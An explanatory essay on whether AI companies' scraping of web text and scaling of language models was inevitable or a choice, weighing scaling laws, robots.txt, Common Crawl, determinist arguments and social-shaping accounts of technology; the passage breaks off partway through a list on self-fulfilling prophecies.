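# Was the race to scrape data and scale up AI inevitable, or a choice?

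## What was scraped, what was scaled, and what "inevitable" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The companies behind them copied much of the public web, usually without asking the people who wrote it, and competed to train ever larger models on the copies. Authors and publishers have objected, many of them in court. A common reply is that nobody could have prevented it, since the text was available, the method worked, and a rival would have done the same. Others answer that specific people chose to do it and could have chosen otherwise. The dispute matters for policy because laws and agreements can only change a development if people's decisions can affect it.

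### Pretraining, compute and scaling laws

A language model gets most of its ability from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next word in a passage, and software compares the prediction with the actual word. The software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, to make the right word a little more probable. This happens billions of times. GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained this way on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Nobody had to label the text or write exercises. The web contains questions followed by answers and articles followed by summaries, so a model that becomes good at predicting web text also picks up some skill at those tasks. Developers therefore wanted varied text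 as well as a lot of it.

They also needed compute, the computation that goes into training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of text, a token being a word or a piece of one. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying the three numbers gives roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. A machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need ten years, so OpenAI spread the work over many graphics chips.

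The case for paying such bills rests on scaling laws. A scaling law is a measured regularity that predicts how a model's error falls as its size, data and compute grow. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many models of different sizes and recorded the loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the word that really came next. When neither data nor compute was the bottleneck, the results fitted a simple curve:

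L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and N₀ a constant. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5 percent, since 2^−0.076 is about 0.95. Similar curves hold for data and compute, and a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. These gains are small for the money spent, but they were attractive because they were regular enough for a company to estimate what a bigger model would achieve before paying for it. GPT-3 then followed the compute trend over a further hundredfold increase, with only slight deviation.

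The curves also linked model size to the amount of text needed. In the 2020 measurements, a model eight times larger needed about five times as much data to avoid a performance penalty. This pattern is not guaranteed to last. MacKenzie (2026), in *AI's Scale*, calls the laws "empirical generalisations, not laws of physics", and Kaplan and colleagues expected the curves to flatten eventually.

### Scraping and robots.txt

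Scraping means copying content from websites automatically and in bulk. It is usually combined with crawling, in which a program follows links from page to page to find content to copy. Search engines depend on both, and people were scraping without asking permission long before language models existed. Brown, Gruen and colleagues (2024), in *Web Scraping for Research*, recall that Microsoft once copied Google's search results to improve Bing. When Google caught it, a Microsoft vice president defended the company partly by saying "Everyone does this".

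Website owners refuse crawlers mainly through robots.txt, a text file at the top level of a site that tells crawlers what they may not collect. Two lines, `User-agent: *` and `Disallow: /`, ask every crawler to stay away from the whole site. Martijn Koster devised the scheme in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his website, according to Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019). The complaints behind The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) were about robots that swamped servers with rapid requests or wandered into useless parts of a site, not about what the robots' owners later did with the copies.

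Two features of that text became important thirty years later. The convention was "not enforced by anybody", and a site with no file, or an empty one, was treated as open to all robots. This makes robots.txt an opt-out, a rule under which content may be used unless its owner objects. Goodwill seemed enough among the few people who wrote crawlers in 1994. Koster (1994) reported in *ANNOUNCE*, a message to a mailing list that July, that the operators of most robots then running either used the file already or had promised to. When the convention became a formal internet standard, Koster (2022) still wrote in *Robots Exclusion Protocol* that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization".

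Compliance with robots.txt now varies by crawler. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, logged 130 self-identified bots on 36 websites at their university for 40 days. On only one busy site, they also posted three successively stricter versions of the file for two weeks each, and compliance fell as the rules tightened. Crawlers for AI search rarely checked the file. Some of the bots that appeared to disobey were probably impostors using a reputable bot's name. An earlier, smaller study that Kim and colleagues cite found better compliance among AI companies. Of the seven AI bots that visited its test site, six had promised to obey the file and did.

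Many developers did not need to crawl the web themselves, because Common Crawl had already done it. This small nonprofit copies billions of pages a month, obeys robots.txt, and gives the archive away. Its founder, Gil Elbaz, left Google worried that the company's hoard of data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) found that supplying AI training data was never Common Crawl's central purpose. For most of the archive's history, its users were mainly researchers from various fields. It now holds over 300 billion pages and probably more than 100 trillion tokens, by the estimate in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Even so, it leaves out pages behind a login, and, as Baack reports, Common Crawl does not consider it even a representative sample of the web. When introductions to the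 subject, such as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), describe pretraining text as "essentially the whole web or at least a massive portion of it", only the second description fits Common Crawl.

To train GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers took 45 terabytes of compressed text from the archive and kept 570 gigabytes after filtering. The filtered text made up 82 percent of the tokens they assembled but 60 percent of the training text, because they sampled more often from sources they considered better. Another 22 percent came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and most of the rest came from two collections of books found on the internet.

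### A short chronology

- 1993: An MIT undergraduate wrote the World Wide Web Wanderer, the first known crawler, to measure the growth of the web.
- 1994: Koster and other robot authors agreed on robots.txt.
- 2007–2008: Elbaz founded Common Crawl, which Common Crawl dates to 2007, with crawling from 2008.
- About 2010: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, and her colleagues assembled ImageNet, a collection of millions of pictures. They hired some 49,000 people online to label them.
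- 2012: AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the annual ImageNet contest. It ran on two graphics chips in Krizhevsky's bedroom and, MacKenzie writes, made 40 percent fewer errors than its best conventional rival.
- 2018–2020: OpenAI followed its first GPT model (2018) with GPT-2 in February 2019. Google trained its T5 models on a cleaned Common Crawl snapshot the same year. The scaling-law paper came out in January 2020 and GPT-3 in May.
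- 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, built on a descendant of GPT-3.
- 2023: The Associated Press licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in July. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December.
- February to August 2026: The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) counted 85 American copyright suits against AI companies in February, and 27 in other countries. By 29 August the American figure on ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) was 138.
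- September to December 2026: Suits and deals continued side by side. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*, listed a new suit by USA Today's owner against OpenAI and new OpenAI contracts with India's two largest newspaper groups. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight more AI copyright suits in that month. Rob Kelly, who tracks licensing, had logged 99 deals by September, and The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) notes that training is fading from them.

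The research institute Epoch AI, which MacKenzie cites, estimates that the compute that goes into leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s. At the lower rate, it grows about a millionfold in ten years.

### Four claims in one question

"Was it inevitable?" bundles together four claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

- Scaling: developers would make models much larger, with data and compute to match.
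- Taking: they would gather the data without permission.
- Racing: frontier developers, the companies training models at or near the highest current level, would compete to be ahead.
- Timing: all this would happen about when it did, with large web-trained models around 2020 and a mass product soon after.

Search engines took the web's text for two decades without training anything like GPT-3 on it, so taking text does not necessarily lead to scaling. A developer could conceivably scale without taking text, by buying it, commissioning it, or keeping to openly licensed data, meaning works in the public domain or released by their owners for reuse. Whether that would have been enough depends on how much such text exists and how good a model it yields. Rivals could also race using licensed data, bidding against each other for archives, and a single public laboratory might have scaled without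 any race. The same steps could have come in the same order ten years later if graphics chips had improved more slowly.

An argument for one claim is therefore weak support for the next. The scaling curves are good evidence that anyone who saw them would be tempted to build larger models, but they don't show whether the training text had to come from people who hadn't agreed to its use.

### Four senses of "inevitable"

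"Inevitable" also has several meanings. In its weakest sense, an inevitable outcome is one that happens eventually. This is easy to believe of many technologies, but it is a weak claim, since a fifty-year delay would not make it false. A stronger sense is that the outcome happens at about this time. The difference matters a lot to lawmakers, because ten years is long enough to settle what copying is lawful before the companies that depend on it have grown rich. "Inevitable" can also mean that the outcome happens by this route, in this case through next-word prediction on scraped text, paid for by private companies. Someone may be sure that powerful AI was coming by 2030 and still doubt that it had to come this way.

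In the last sense, an inevitable outcome happens whatever anyone decides. People often slip into this sense from the others, but it is different in kind. Nearly every company in OpenAI's position might have scaled its models, but each would have done so by deciding to. Scaling laws predict the loss if somebody pays for the compute, but not whether anybody will. OpenAI, founded in 2015, was willing to pay before it had the measurements in its 2020 scaling-law paper. MacKenzie quotes Sam Altman, a co-founder, recalling a "religious, level of belief" from the start that improvement with scale would not stop.

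Some arguments depend on switching between these senses of "inevitable". "Someone would have done it eventually" may well be true, but it does not follow that a given company's decision to do it in a given year changed nothing.

### Contingency as a matter of degree

Most outcomes fall somewhere between inevitable and accidental, so it helps to measure contingency on a scale. An outcome's robustness is the share of realistic histories from a given starting date in which it still occurs. In these histories, a funder might decline, a researcher might take another job, or a court might rule three years earlier. An outcome is robust if it occurs in nearly all of them and contingent if small changes often prevent it.

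Whether an outcome was inevitable depends heavily on how specifically one describes it. For example, the outcome "an electric bulb with a glowing filament, fit for the home, by 1900" looks very robust. Joseph Swan in England and Thomas Edison in the United States both had working carbon-filament lamps by the end of 1879, and Hiram Maxim and St George Lane-Fox showed their own at the Paris electrical exhibition of 1881. Without Edison, people would still have had electric light, probably within a year or two. "A bulb with a filament of carbonised bamboo" occurs in a smaller share of histories, because bamboo was Edison's choice and Swan used treated cotton thread. "A bulb that screws into its socket" varies even within actual history, since American bulbs screw in while many British ones push in and twist.

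Adding detail to an outcome, or joining it to other claims, can lower its robustness but never raise it, because every history that contains the more specific outcome also contains the less specific one. Suppose, for illustration, that scaling recurs in 80 percent of histories, taking recurs in 80 percent of those, and so on through racing and timing. All four then recur together in 0.8⁴ of histories, or about 41 percent, so the whole path is less likely than not even though each step is likely. Two people can agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether AI's path was inevitable, if one means "somebody trains a very large model on a great deal of text by 2040" and the other means "private companies do it around 2020 with text they never asked for".

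Nobody can rerun history and count how often it turns out the same way, so estimates of inevitability rely on indirect evidence, such as how many people reached the same result independently, what happened in places or industries where conditions differed a little, and how close the decisions were. They also depend on which changes count as realistic and on the starting date. The fewer changes are admitted, the more inevitable any outcome looks. A sensible rule admits only changes that somebody at the time had both the power and some reason to make. The starting date matters because the available alternatives change over time. In 1993, before robots.txt existed, a web on which crawlers had to ask first was still a fairly small change away. By 2020, Common Crawl had twelve years of pages free to download, and OpenAI had published the curve showing how models would improve with more data and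 compute.

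## The case that it was bound to happen

Technological determinism is the family of views on which technology follows its own course and human choices change little of it. A determinist would expect the value of the web's text to have broken down any rule that crawlers must ask first. The fullest recent statement of the view about AI comes from the founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate every job in the economy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but these only delay its arrival at the bottom. The essay is about AI that replaces workers and does not discuss scraping. Its reasoning is general, though, and at full strength it runs like this:

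1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions, so they become possible in a roughly fixed order.
2. Once an invention is possible, somebody makes it soon, and often several people do so independently.
3. Many problems have only one efficient solution, so societies that have never met arrive at the same technologies.
4. When a technology brings large, quick advantages that nothing else can supply, attempts to forgo it fail.
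5. Advanced AI brings such advantages.

It follows that people will build advanced AI, by roughly the route they have taken so far, whatever anyone decides.

### Inventions come in order

The economist Robert Heilbroner made the classic case that technologies arrive in a fixed order. *Do Machines Make History?* (Heilbroner, 1967) argues that the steam mill had to follow the hand mill because two constraints operate in every period. People can build little beyond what they know, and they need the skill and supporting industries to make the parts. James Watt and Matthew Boulton understood steam but struggled to make a piston that fitted its cylinder. Heilbroner added that technology rarely leaps ahead, noting that nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500. Large language models fit this picture well. They needed fast chips, large amounts of digital text and decades of work on neural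 networks, and no one person could have supplied all of that in 1970.

This premise is hard to dispute, but it is weaker than it looks, because knowing what an invention depends on doesn't tell us what will be invented next. Electric lamps require generators, but a society with generators does not have to make lamps. In hindsight, Common Crawl, graphics chips and the scaling-law paper look like a fixed sequence of steps leading to today's models, because a historian who starts from the result leaves out the research that led elsewhere. Heilbroner conceded that reasoning about technical sequences easily mistakes "after" for "because of". To show that inventions arrive in clusters and not at random, he cited a count of 21 basically different means of flying, but the same count shows that engineers who wanted to fly had 21 options.

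Determinists can answer that a forecast doesn't depend on hindsight. Heilbroner thought many scientists could predict the general capabilities of technology 25 or even 50 years ahead. But he granted that some past predictions had been ludicrous, and he did not expect anyone to produce a timetable. These forecasts are much better support for a broad expectation, such as that machines would some day handle language, than for the particular path developers took.

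### Several inventors at once

Most of the evidence that inventions appear promptly comes from multiple discovery, in which several people independently make the same invention or finding at about the same time. Barnett and colleagues give good examples. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of extracting aluminium with an electric current, without knowing of each other. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed nearly identical designs for a telephone at the patent office.

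The sociologist Robert K. Merton built a theory on such cases. He argued in 1961 that multiples are the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once are "the residual cases, requiring special explanation". One of his examples is close to an experiment, because many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death and other scientists made them again without his help, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts. Merton (1963) noted that historians, inventors, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had repeatedly pointed out multiples over the previous century and a half. More recently, Lemley drew on surveys of hundreds of significant technologies in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* and concluded that two or more independent teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time.

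These counts include only inventions that somebody made, so they measure how often an invention had several inventors, given that it had at least one. The determinist needs to know how often people make an invention soon after it becomes possible. Nobody can list the inventions that everyone missed, so a world full of missed opportunities could produce the same lists. Even among famous inventions, the rate of multiple invention may be lower than Lemley suggests. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter 2025) covers about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, more than one person had worked on the invention or at least described it in workable form. For 72, or 38 percent of the total, more than one effort succeeded or came close.

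Studies of whole fields find far fewer multiples. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several, including one on structural biology, where researchers register almost every protein structure they work out before they publish it. Teams had independently worked on the same protein in 2.9 percent of cases. The rate of simultaneous invention in patents was far lower still. Clancy then estimates how long it would take for someone else to publish an idea that a researcher drops. If there is a 3 percent chance of this each year, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 percent.

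Determinists have a good reply. Most papers and patents are minor, and important problems attract many researchers. In the protein data, the most popular cluster attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. If an important idea has a 10 percent chance of being found each year, the chance that it stays unfound for twenty years drops to 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Clancy concludes that the main lines of science and technology are robust, but the smaller offshoots are not. He worries about one exception, ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people are looking for them. Potter suspects that this exception is small, because his list includes inventions of that kind and still has many that were made independently more than once, but he calls the evidence weak.

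Research communities that lost contact with each other offer a better test, since they are the closest thing to running history twice. Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation during the Cold War. Clancy quotes the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America likely to know the answer. Soviet mathematicians turned out to have done a lot of work on such problems, so able people can miss a whole body of results for decades. Yet when the Soviet work became available, the number of American papers and the citations to them changed little, which is roughly what one would expect if both sides had already found the most important results.

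Some inventions also arrived long after they became possible. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes "sleeping beauties", which people knew about for a long time before anyone put in the money or effort, such as semaphore systems for long-range signalling. Charles Babbage envisioned a mechanical calculator in the 1820s that engineers had mostly built by 1991, although the workshops of his day could probably have made the parts. According to Roots of Progress' *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, a delay needs explaining only if the invention was technically possible and had a market. Determinists can use this sensible test to handle such cases, but it changes their premise, because markets depend on wages, laws and governments. Heilbroner's own example is the system of interchangeable parts, which manufacturers introduced in France and then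 independently in England. It failed to take root in either country for lack of government interest or market demand, but succeeded in the United States, where the government backed it and labour was expensive.

For AI, Barnett and colleagues offer only a single comparison of dates. From the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, they infer that enough compute to train a model at the level of GPT-4, a more capable successor to GPT-3, became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. This short gap suggests that a shortage of compute was a large part of what had held such models back. But it is one model, and the gap shows how fast the leader moved. Others may not have moved as fast. The gap would be the same whether a dozen companies were about to train such a model or only one was willing to. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago argues that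 people pushed AI forward well before it made economic sense. Wealthy donors who expected no return promised OpenAI a billion dollars, and Google published the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable.

### Aztecs and Spaniards

The case for convergence rests largely on similarities between two civilisations that had developed apart for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues write that when Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, both the Aztecs and the Spanish had irrigation, rectangular street grids, the concept of zero, currency, a hereditary nobility and tax collectors. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

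Barnett and colleagues picked the similarities after looking at both societies. Any two large societies have something in common, and a list of what they share will look impressive if nobody counts the differences. A fair test would choose the list of technologies before comparing the societies. For example, Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently. People in Mesoamerica did know of the wheel, because they put wheels on children's toys. But Drago points out that they had no carts or wagons, although the Maya built a nearly straight causeway more than sixty miles long. Historians often blame the lack of suitable draught animals. Drago replies that people can push carts and wheelbarrows themselves, and that the Incas, who did have llamas, loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. Even if the lack of animals explains part of it,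 knowing about the wheel was clearly not enough to make people use it for transport.

Matthijs Maas, who writes on the history of technology and the future of AI, describes premodern societies whose technology diverged in this way. Cahokia in North America, for instance, became a complex and dominant hierarchical society without any writing system. In *No True Scotland*, Maas argues that it would be circular to dismiss such places as not really technological civilisations. If a society only counts once it has writing, roads and stone monuments, then the claim that all civilisations converge on these things is true by definition. The surviving evidence is also lopsided, because archaeologists know much more about people who built in stone. In the second century CE the Kushan, in what is now Peshawar, built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall, higher than almost anything in Rome, but lightning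 eventually burned them down.

A better determinist reply is that industrial capitalism changed how technology develops. In a later essay, which Maas quotes, Heilbroner wrote that an "economic force field" guides technical change in modern market societies, so earlier change looks more contingent. Maas objects that historians still disagree about whether coal, printing, population or a culture of improvement caused the industrial revolution, which makes it hard to say which earlier inventions were necessary. Heilbroner's distinction still seems reasonable for AI. The companies that scaled language models around 2020 read the same papers and bought chips in the same market, so Cahokia is a poor guide to what they would do, although a determinist who excludes Cahokia for this reason must also exclude the Aztecs.

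The same distinction makes determinism depend on institutions. Heilbroner thought in 1967 that determinism described one period of history, in which markets had set technical change loose while "the agencies for the control or guidance of technology are still rudimentary". He expected the problem to last until the public gained much more control over technology. On this version of determinism, AI's course was hard to change because people had few institutions for changing it, but they could build more.

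### Advantages too large to refuse

Even if an invention is easy to find, a society might decline to develop it. Barnett and colleagues accept that societies have restrained nuclear power and human cloning. They say this was possible because other energy sources can replace nuclear power, and cloning would take many decades to bring benefits. They argue that the real test is a technology with unique and irreplaceable capabilities that gives "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" to those who adopt it. They think AI easily fits this description, because a machine could in principle do any task, so a country that refused AI would soon fall far behind the others.

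Drago objects that this narrows the original claim. In the essay, technologies at first emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, but later only those with a decisive advantage are certain to come. He also calls the position unfalsifiable, because whenever a society gives up a technology, a determinist can say its advantage was never decisive. That would be fatal if determinists judged the advantage by what happened, but they could instead rate technologies beforehand on the cost of substitutes and on how large and how quick the gain is, then check whether restraint fails where the ratings are high. The criterion would then be testable, and it is probably the most useful idea in the essay.

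It is less clear that the criterion explains the path AI has taken. Whether a technology has substitutes depends partly on people's choices. Drago's example is renewable energy, which could not compete with fossil fuels on cost until governments subsidised it and investors supported it through years of losses. The size of the advantage also changes over time. GPT-3 did not let any country outgrow its neighbours in 2020, and OpenAI was paying for gains it expected from later models. The criterion therefore applies better to the full automation that Mechanize predicts than to the early decisions to scale.

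The argument applies even less well to the data. The argument is that nothing can replace a highly capable AI system. To show that developers were also bound to take text without permission, a determinist would have to add that copying was the only efficient way to get enough of it. Copying was cheap partly because robots.txt was voluntary and no court had yet made developers pay for it, and people could have changed both.

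### Eventually, but in what order and when

Barnett and colleagues begin by claiming that humanity will develop the same technologies "in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", whatever choices people make. By the middle of the essay they allow that "delaying or regulating" the use of a technology may be possible, and claim only that people cannot forgo it entirely. They do not estimate how long a delay could last. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a writer who also leans towards determinism, points out that plenty of the world's water has not reached the sea, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. It also draws a comparison with the British Empire, which was probably too costly to last. Canada and Australia gained their independence slowly and calmly, while India's independence displaced millions of people and hundreds of thousands died. All three countries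 became independent, but few people would say that the way it happened made no difference.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a more careful version of determinism. As Sandberg states it, unless scientific and technological efforts effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture is about capabilities such as flight, not particular machines, and it sets no dates. Sandberg says that over the very long run it is in a sense a denial of path dependence, the way early and sometimes accidental steps make later alternatives harder to adopt. In the meantime, the order of inventions is highly contingent. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, they could have prevented the massive pandemics that followed European contact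 with the Americas.

Sandberg treats this as a reason to intervene. If dangerous technologies are coming eventually, he argues, people should try to develop the protective ones first. He also suggests trying to keep the conjecture from coming true, since some of the capabilities it covers could end civilisation. That makes it an odd argument for letting technology take its course. For language models, the conjecture supports "inevitable" only in the weakest sense, that people would some day build machines that write fluent prose.

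### Whether inevitability would excuse anyone

Even if the determinists are right about advanced AI, it does not follow that AI is good or that the people building it are free of blame. Death is not good just because everyone dies eventually, and a murderer cannot plead that the victim would have died anyway. Barnett and colleagues argue briefly that full automation is desirable, and they base this on material abundance and longer lives rather than on its being inevitable. But they also write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to do it, which can sound as though the people who hasten it have little to answer for.

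Drago's title refers to John Calvin, the Protestant reformer who taught that God decides before people are born who will be saved. Drago thinks the belief in preordained technology appeals to people because it leaves nobody to blame, and compares "the incentives made me do it" with "I was just following orders". *Water Above the Ocean* takes the determinist side but similarly concludes that people who speed up automation are not "innocent agents of gravity", because they leave society less time to adapt and prepare. This seems right even on Mechanize's own terms, since a company that can hasten automation is responsible for how much sooner it happens.

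One of Drago's arguments is weaker. The Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement, and he writes that people who truly believed their cause was inevitable would not need to do anything for it. But someone can consistently believe that something is coming and still work to speed it up. The advertisement does show that the founders gain if engineers believe them. Drago has an interest too, as co-founder of a company building AI meant to keep people economically useful.

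Inevitability would weaken the case for refusing to take part if someone else would do the same thing at the same time and in the same way. Even then, the people who did it would still have obligations to others. If some company was always going to copy a novelist's books, the company that copied them could still owe the novelist money.

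## The case that it was a choice

Social shaping is the view that institutions, interests and beliefs help shape which technologies people build and what form they take. In *Introductory essay*, MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999) agree with determinists that new technology mostly grows out of existing technology and has large effects on how people live, but they deny that it develops by a logic of its own and then acts on society from outside. They think this belief is also harmful, because it leads people to ask how to adapt to a technology and forget to ask how to shape it.

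MacKenzie and Wajcman answer the argument from multiple discovery. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas suggested that the steamboat was inevitable once the boat and the steam engine existed, and pointed to the many inventions that several people had made independently. MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that inventions that look the same often turn out to differ in important ways. This is a good reply to the claim that a particular design was bound to appear, but a much weaker one to the claim that some kind of steamboat was coming.

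### How the bicycle got its shape

The best-known method for studying such differences comes from Pinch and Bijker's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). They borrowed the rule from the sociology of science that researchers should explain accepted and rejected beliefs in the same way. A sociologist who follows this rule cannot say that physicists believed in X-rays because X-rays exist, but believed in N-rays, which do not exist, because of social pressure. For technology, the rule means that "it worked better" does not sufficiently explain why a design won, because people first had to agree on what counted as working.

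Pinch and Bijker's example is the bicycle. In the 1870s the usual machine was the Ordinary, or penny-farthing, which had a very large front wheel. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists manufacturers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and people who disliked cycling among the groups with a view of it. A young athlete could enjoy the height and danger that put other people off. Pinch and Bijker call this interpretative flexibility. The same object means different things to different groups, so they disagree about which of its features are problems.

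The air tyre shows how such disagreements end. John Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration. According to UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university course notes, few people liked it at first because it was ugly and hard to engineer, and sporting cyclists did not mind vibration. But they did care about speed, and the tyre won because it made bicycles faster, which was not the problem Dunlop had in mind. By about 1898, people took "bicycle" to mean a low one with a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres. Pinch and Bijker call this settling of the argument closure. In *The social construction of technology*, a later account of their theory, design stops when the relevant groups accept that the thing works for them.

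The racers accepted the tyre only because it was faster, and its speed was not a matter of choice. People did decide that speed mattered more than looks, so the example supports a moderate version of the theory.

Language models fit the moderate version fairly well. The journalist Karen Hao told The Intercept (2026) that the public now associates AI with large language models and enormous data centres, although AI includes many other methods. This looks like closure, but a company with enough money can settle a design while other people still object to it. Many of the writers whose work developers copied have never accepted the arrangement, and some are suing. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* questions more generally whether Pinch and Bijker's theory deals adequately with conflict between groups.

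### Missiles and supercomputers

Nuclear missiles became more accurate with each generation. MacKenzie argues in *Inventing Accuracy*, a history of missile guidance, that this was not a natural or inevitable result of technical change. He gives part of the explanation in *Knowing Machines*, a later collection of essays. Some people thought greater accuracy was undesirable, because a missile that can hit the other side's weapons makes a first strike more tempting. But they often felt unable to oppose it, since they assumed that it was coming anyway and that no arms control agreement could stop it. Their failure to oppose it helped make it possible.

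MacKenzie's evidence is more detailed for supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry roughly agreed on how fast the machines would improve, for example tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA10 told MacKenzie he had decided it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A microchip expert had told the designer to expect a fourfold gain from better chips, so he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by making several processors work in parallel.

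Designers therefore used the forecast as their target. It also discouraged them from aiming higher, because a more ambitious machine would have been riskier and more expensive, and few customers would pay more than about $20 million. The industry kept to the expected rate partly because everyone was designing for it.

MacKenzie concludes that a technological trajectory is an institution. It continues because people have interests in its continuing and make plans that assume it will. Many confident predictions about technology still fail, and he accepts that the material world limits which ones can succeed. For example, the ETA10's designer expected chips four times as fast, but that expectation could not have produced them if engineers had been unable to make them.

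### Early leads

Economists call a related idea path dependence. Brian Arthur, in a passage that the blog Snarkmarket reproduces, describes how it works for technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Suppose two designs start out equally good and each improves by 1 percent with every new user. If the first ten users happen to choose the same design, it becomes about 10 percent better than the other, which gives the eleventh user a reason to choose it too. The losing design may have had more potential that nobody discovers.

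Paul David's example is the QWERTY keyboard. According to *Perspectives on Path Dependence*, the layout slowed typists down so that the moving parts of mechanical typewriters would not jam. People still use it on digital keyboards, which cannot jam. Economists dispute how much faster any other layout would be, so QWERTY is weaker evidence of a serious mistake than its fame suggests. David also argued, in a passage MacKenzie quotes, that when buyers gain from using the same system as everyone else, a system can win merely because they expect it to.

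Clancy's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* covers the arguments on both sides. The case against inevitability is that much of technology combines existing parts, and a thousand parts can form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. Inventors explore these combinations haphazardly, and the few designs that get an early lead tend to keep it. On the other hand, most combinations may be useless, in which case inventors will keep finding the same good ones. They can also discover the same regularities in nature by many routes and, unlike biological evolution, can look ahead.

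Clancy expects the major paradigms to be discovered eventually, as he did in his review of independent discovery, but he thinks policy can greatly affect the timing, order and details of technologies. This is a judgement drawn from several bodies of research, and it seems about right for AI. The scaling laws look like a regularity that anyone who trained networks of many sizes could have found. Private companies' use of people's text without asking them looks much more like a detail, which policy can affect, although it matters a great deal to those people.

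### OpenAI's decision to scale

In *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao makes the most detailed argument that AI's path was a choice. She interviewed about 260 people for the book, 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff, according to *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025). Her account begins with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which was already trying to build artificial general intelligence, usually meaning a system that matches people across most intellectual work. Hao told Hendrix that DeepMind had not treated this as a race or as something that needed enormous resources. OpenAI's founders set up their laboratory to rival Google and wanted it to stay ahead.

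On Karen Hao's account, OpenAI first chose to race, and scaling followed from that choice. If the first to succeed takes everything, speed matters most. OpenAI could have looked for better algorithms that needed less data and compute, but no one could predict when that research would succeed, and enlarging methods that already worked was faster. In *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI*, Hao summarises the priorities as "speed over efficiency, speed over safety, speed over exploratory research". Google, Meta and newer companies then joined the race.

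MacKenzie traces the belief further back. For decades most AI researchers preferred systems that applied explicit rules, and neural networks were a minority interest. Geoffrey Hinton, one of their main supporters, recalled in 2019 that his side had blamed its poor results on having the wrong algorithms, when "it was mainly a question of scale". AlexNet's victory in 2012 seemed to prove this. Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, took the lesson to OpenAI, which he co-founded. OpenAI's researchers later tested the belief, which Altman called "like, religious", by measuring the scaling laws.

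MacKenzie and Wajcman point out that engineers who take an earlier success as their model still have to decide how to use it. AlexNet had needed only two graphics chips but a huge number of hand-labelled pictures, so someone could have drawn a different lesson from it, that AI needed better data more than bigger machines.

If the belief in scale came mainly from OpenAI's wish to beat Google, a few different decisions at one company might have changed a lot. But if many neural-network researchers already believed in scale, more people were likely to make the same bet. The Nation's 2025 review of Hao's book says that Silicon Valley valued scale long before OpenAI existed. That is good evidence for social shaping, but it makes OpenAI's decision look less unusual.

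### How the belief could make itself true

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that brings about its own truth, as King and Mertens define it in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*. Ferraro, Pfeffer and Sutton (2009), in *How and Why Theories Matter*, add that people must know of a theory and be able to act on it before it can fulfil itself. Both conditions held for scaling once OpenAI had published its curves and large companies had money to spend. The process would go like this:

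1. Researchers and founders come to believe that larger models will keep improving and that the best model will earn most of the rewards.
2. Investors who share the belief pay for chips and data centres. Researchers at the bank Morgan Stanley, whom MacKenzie cites, expected the world to spend $2.9 trillion on data centres from 2025 to 2028.
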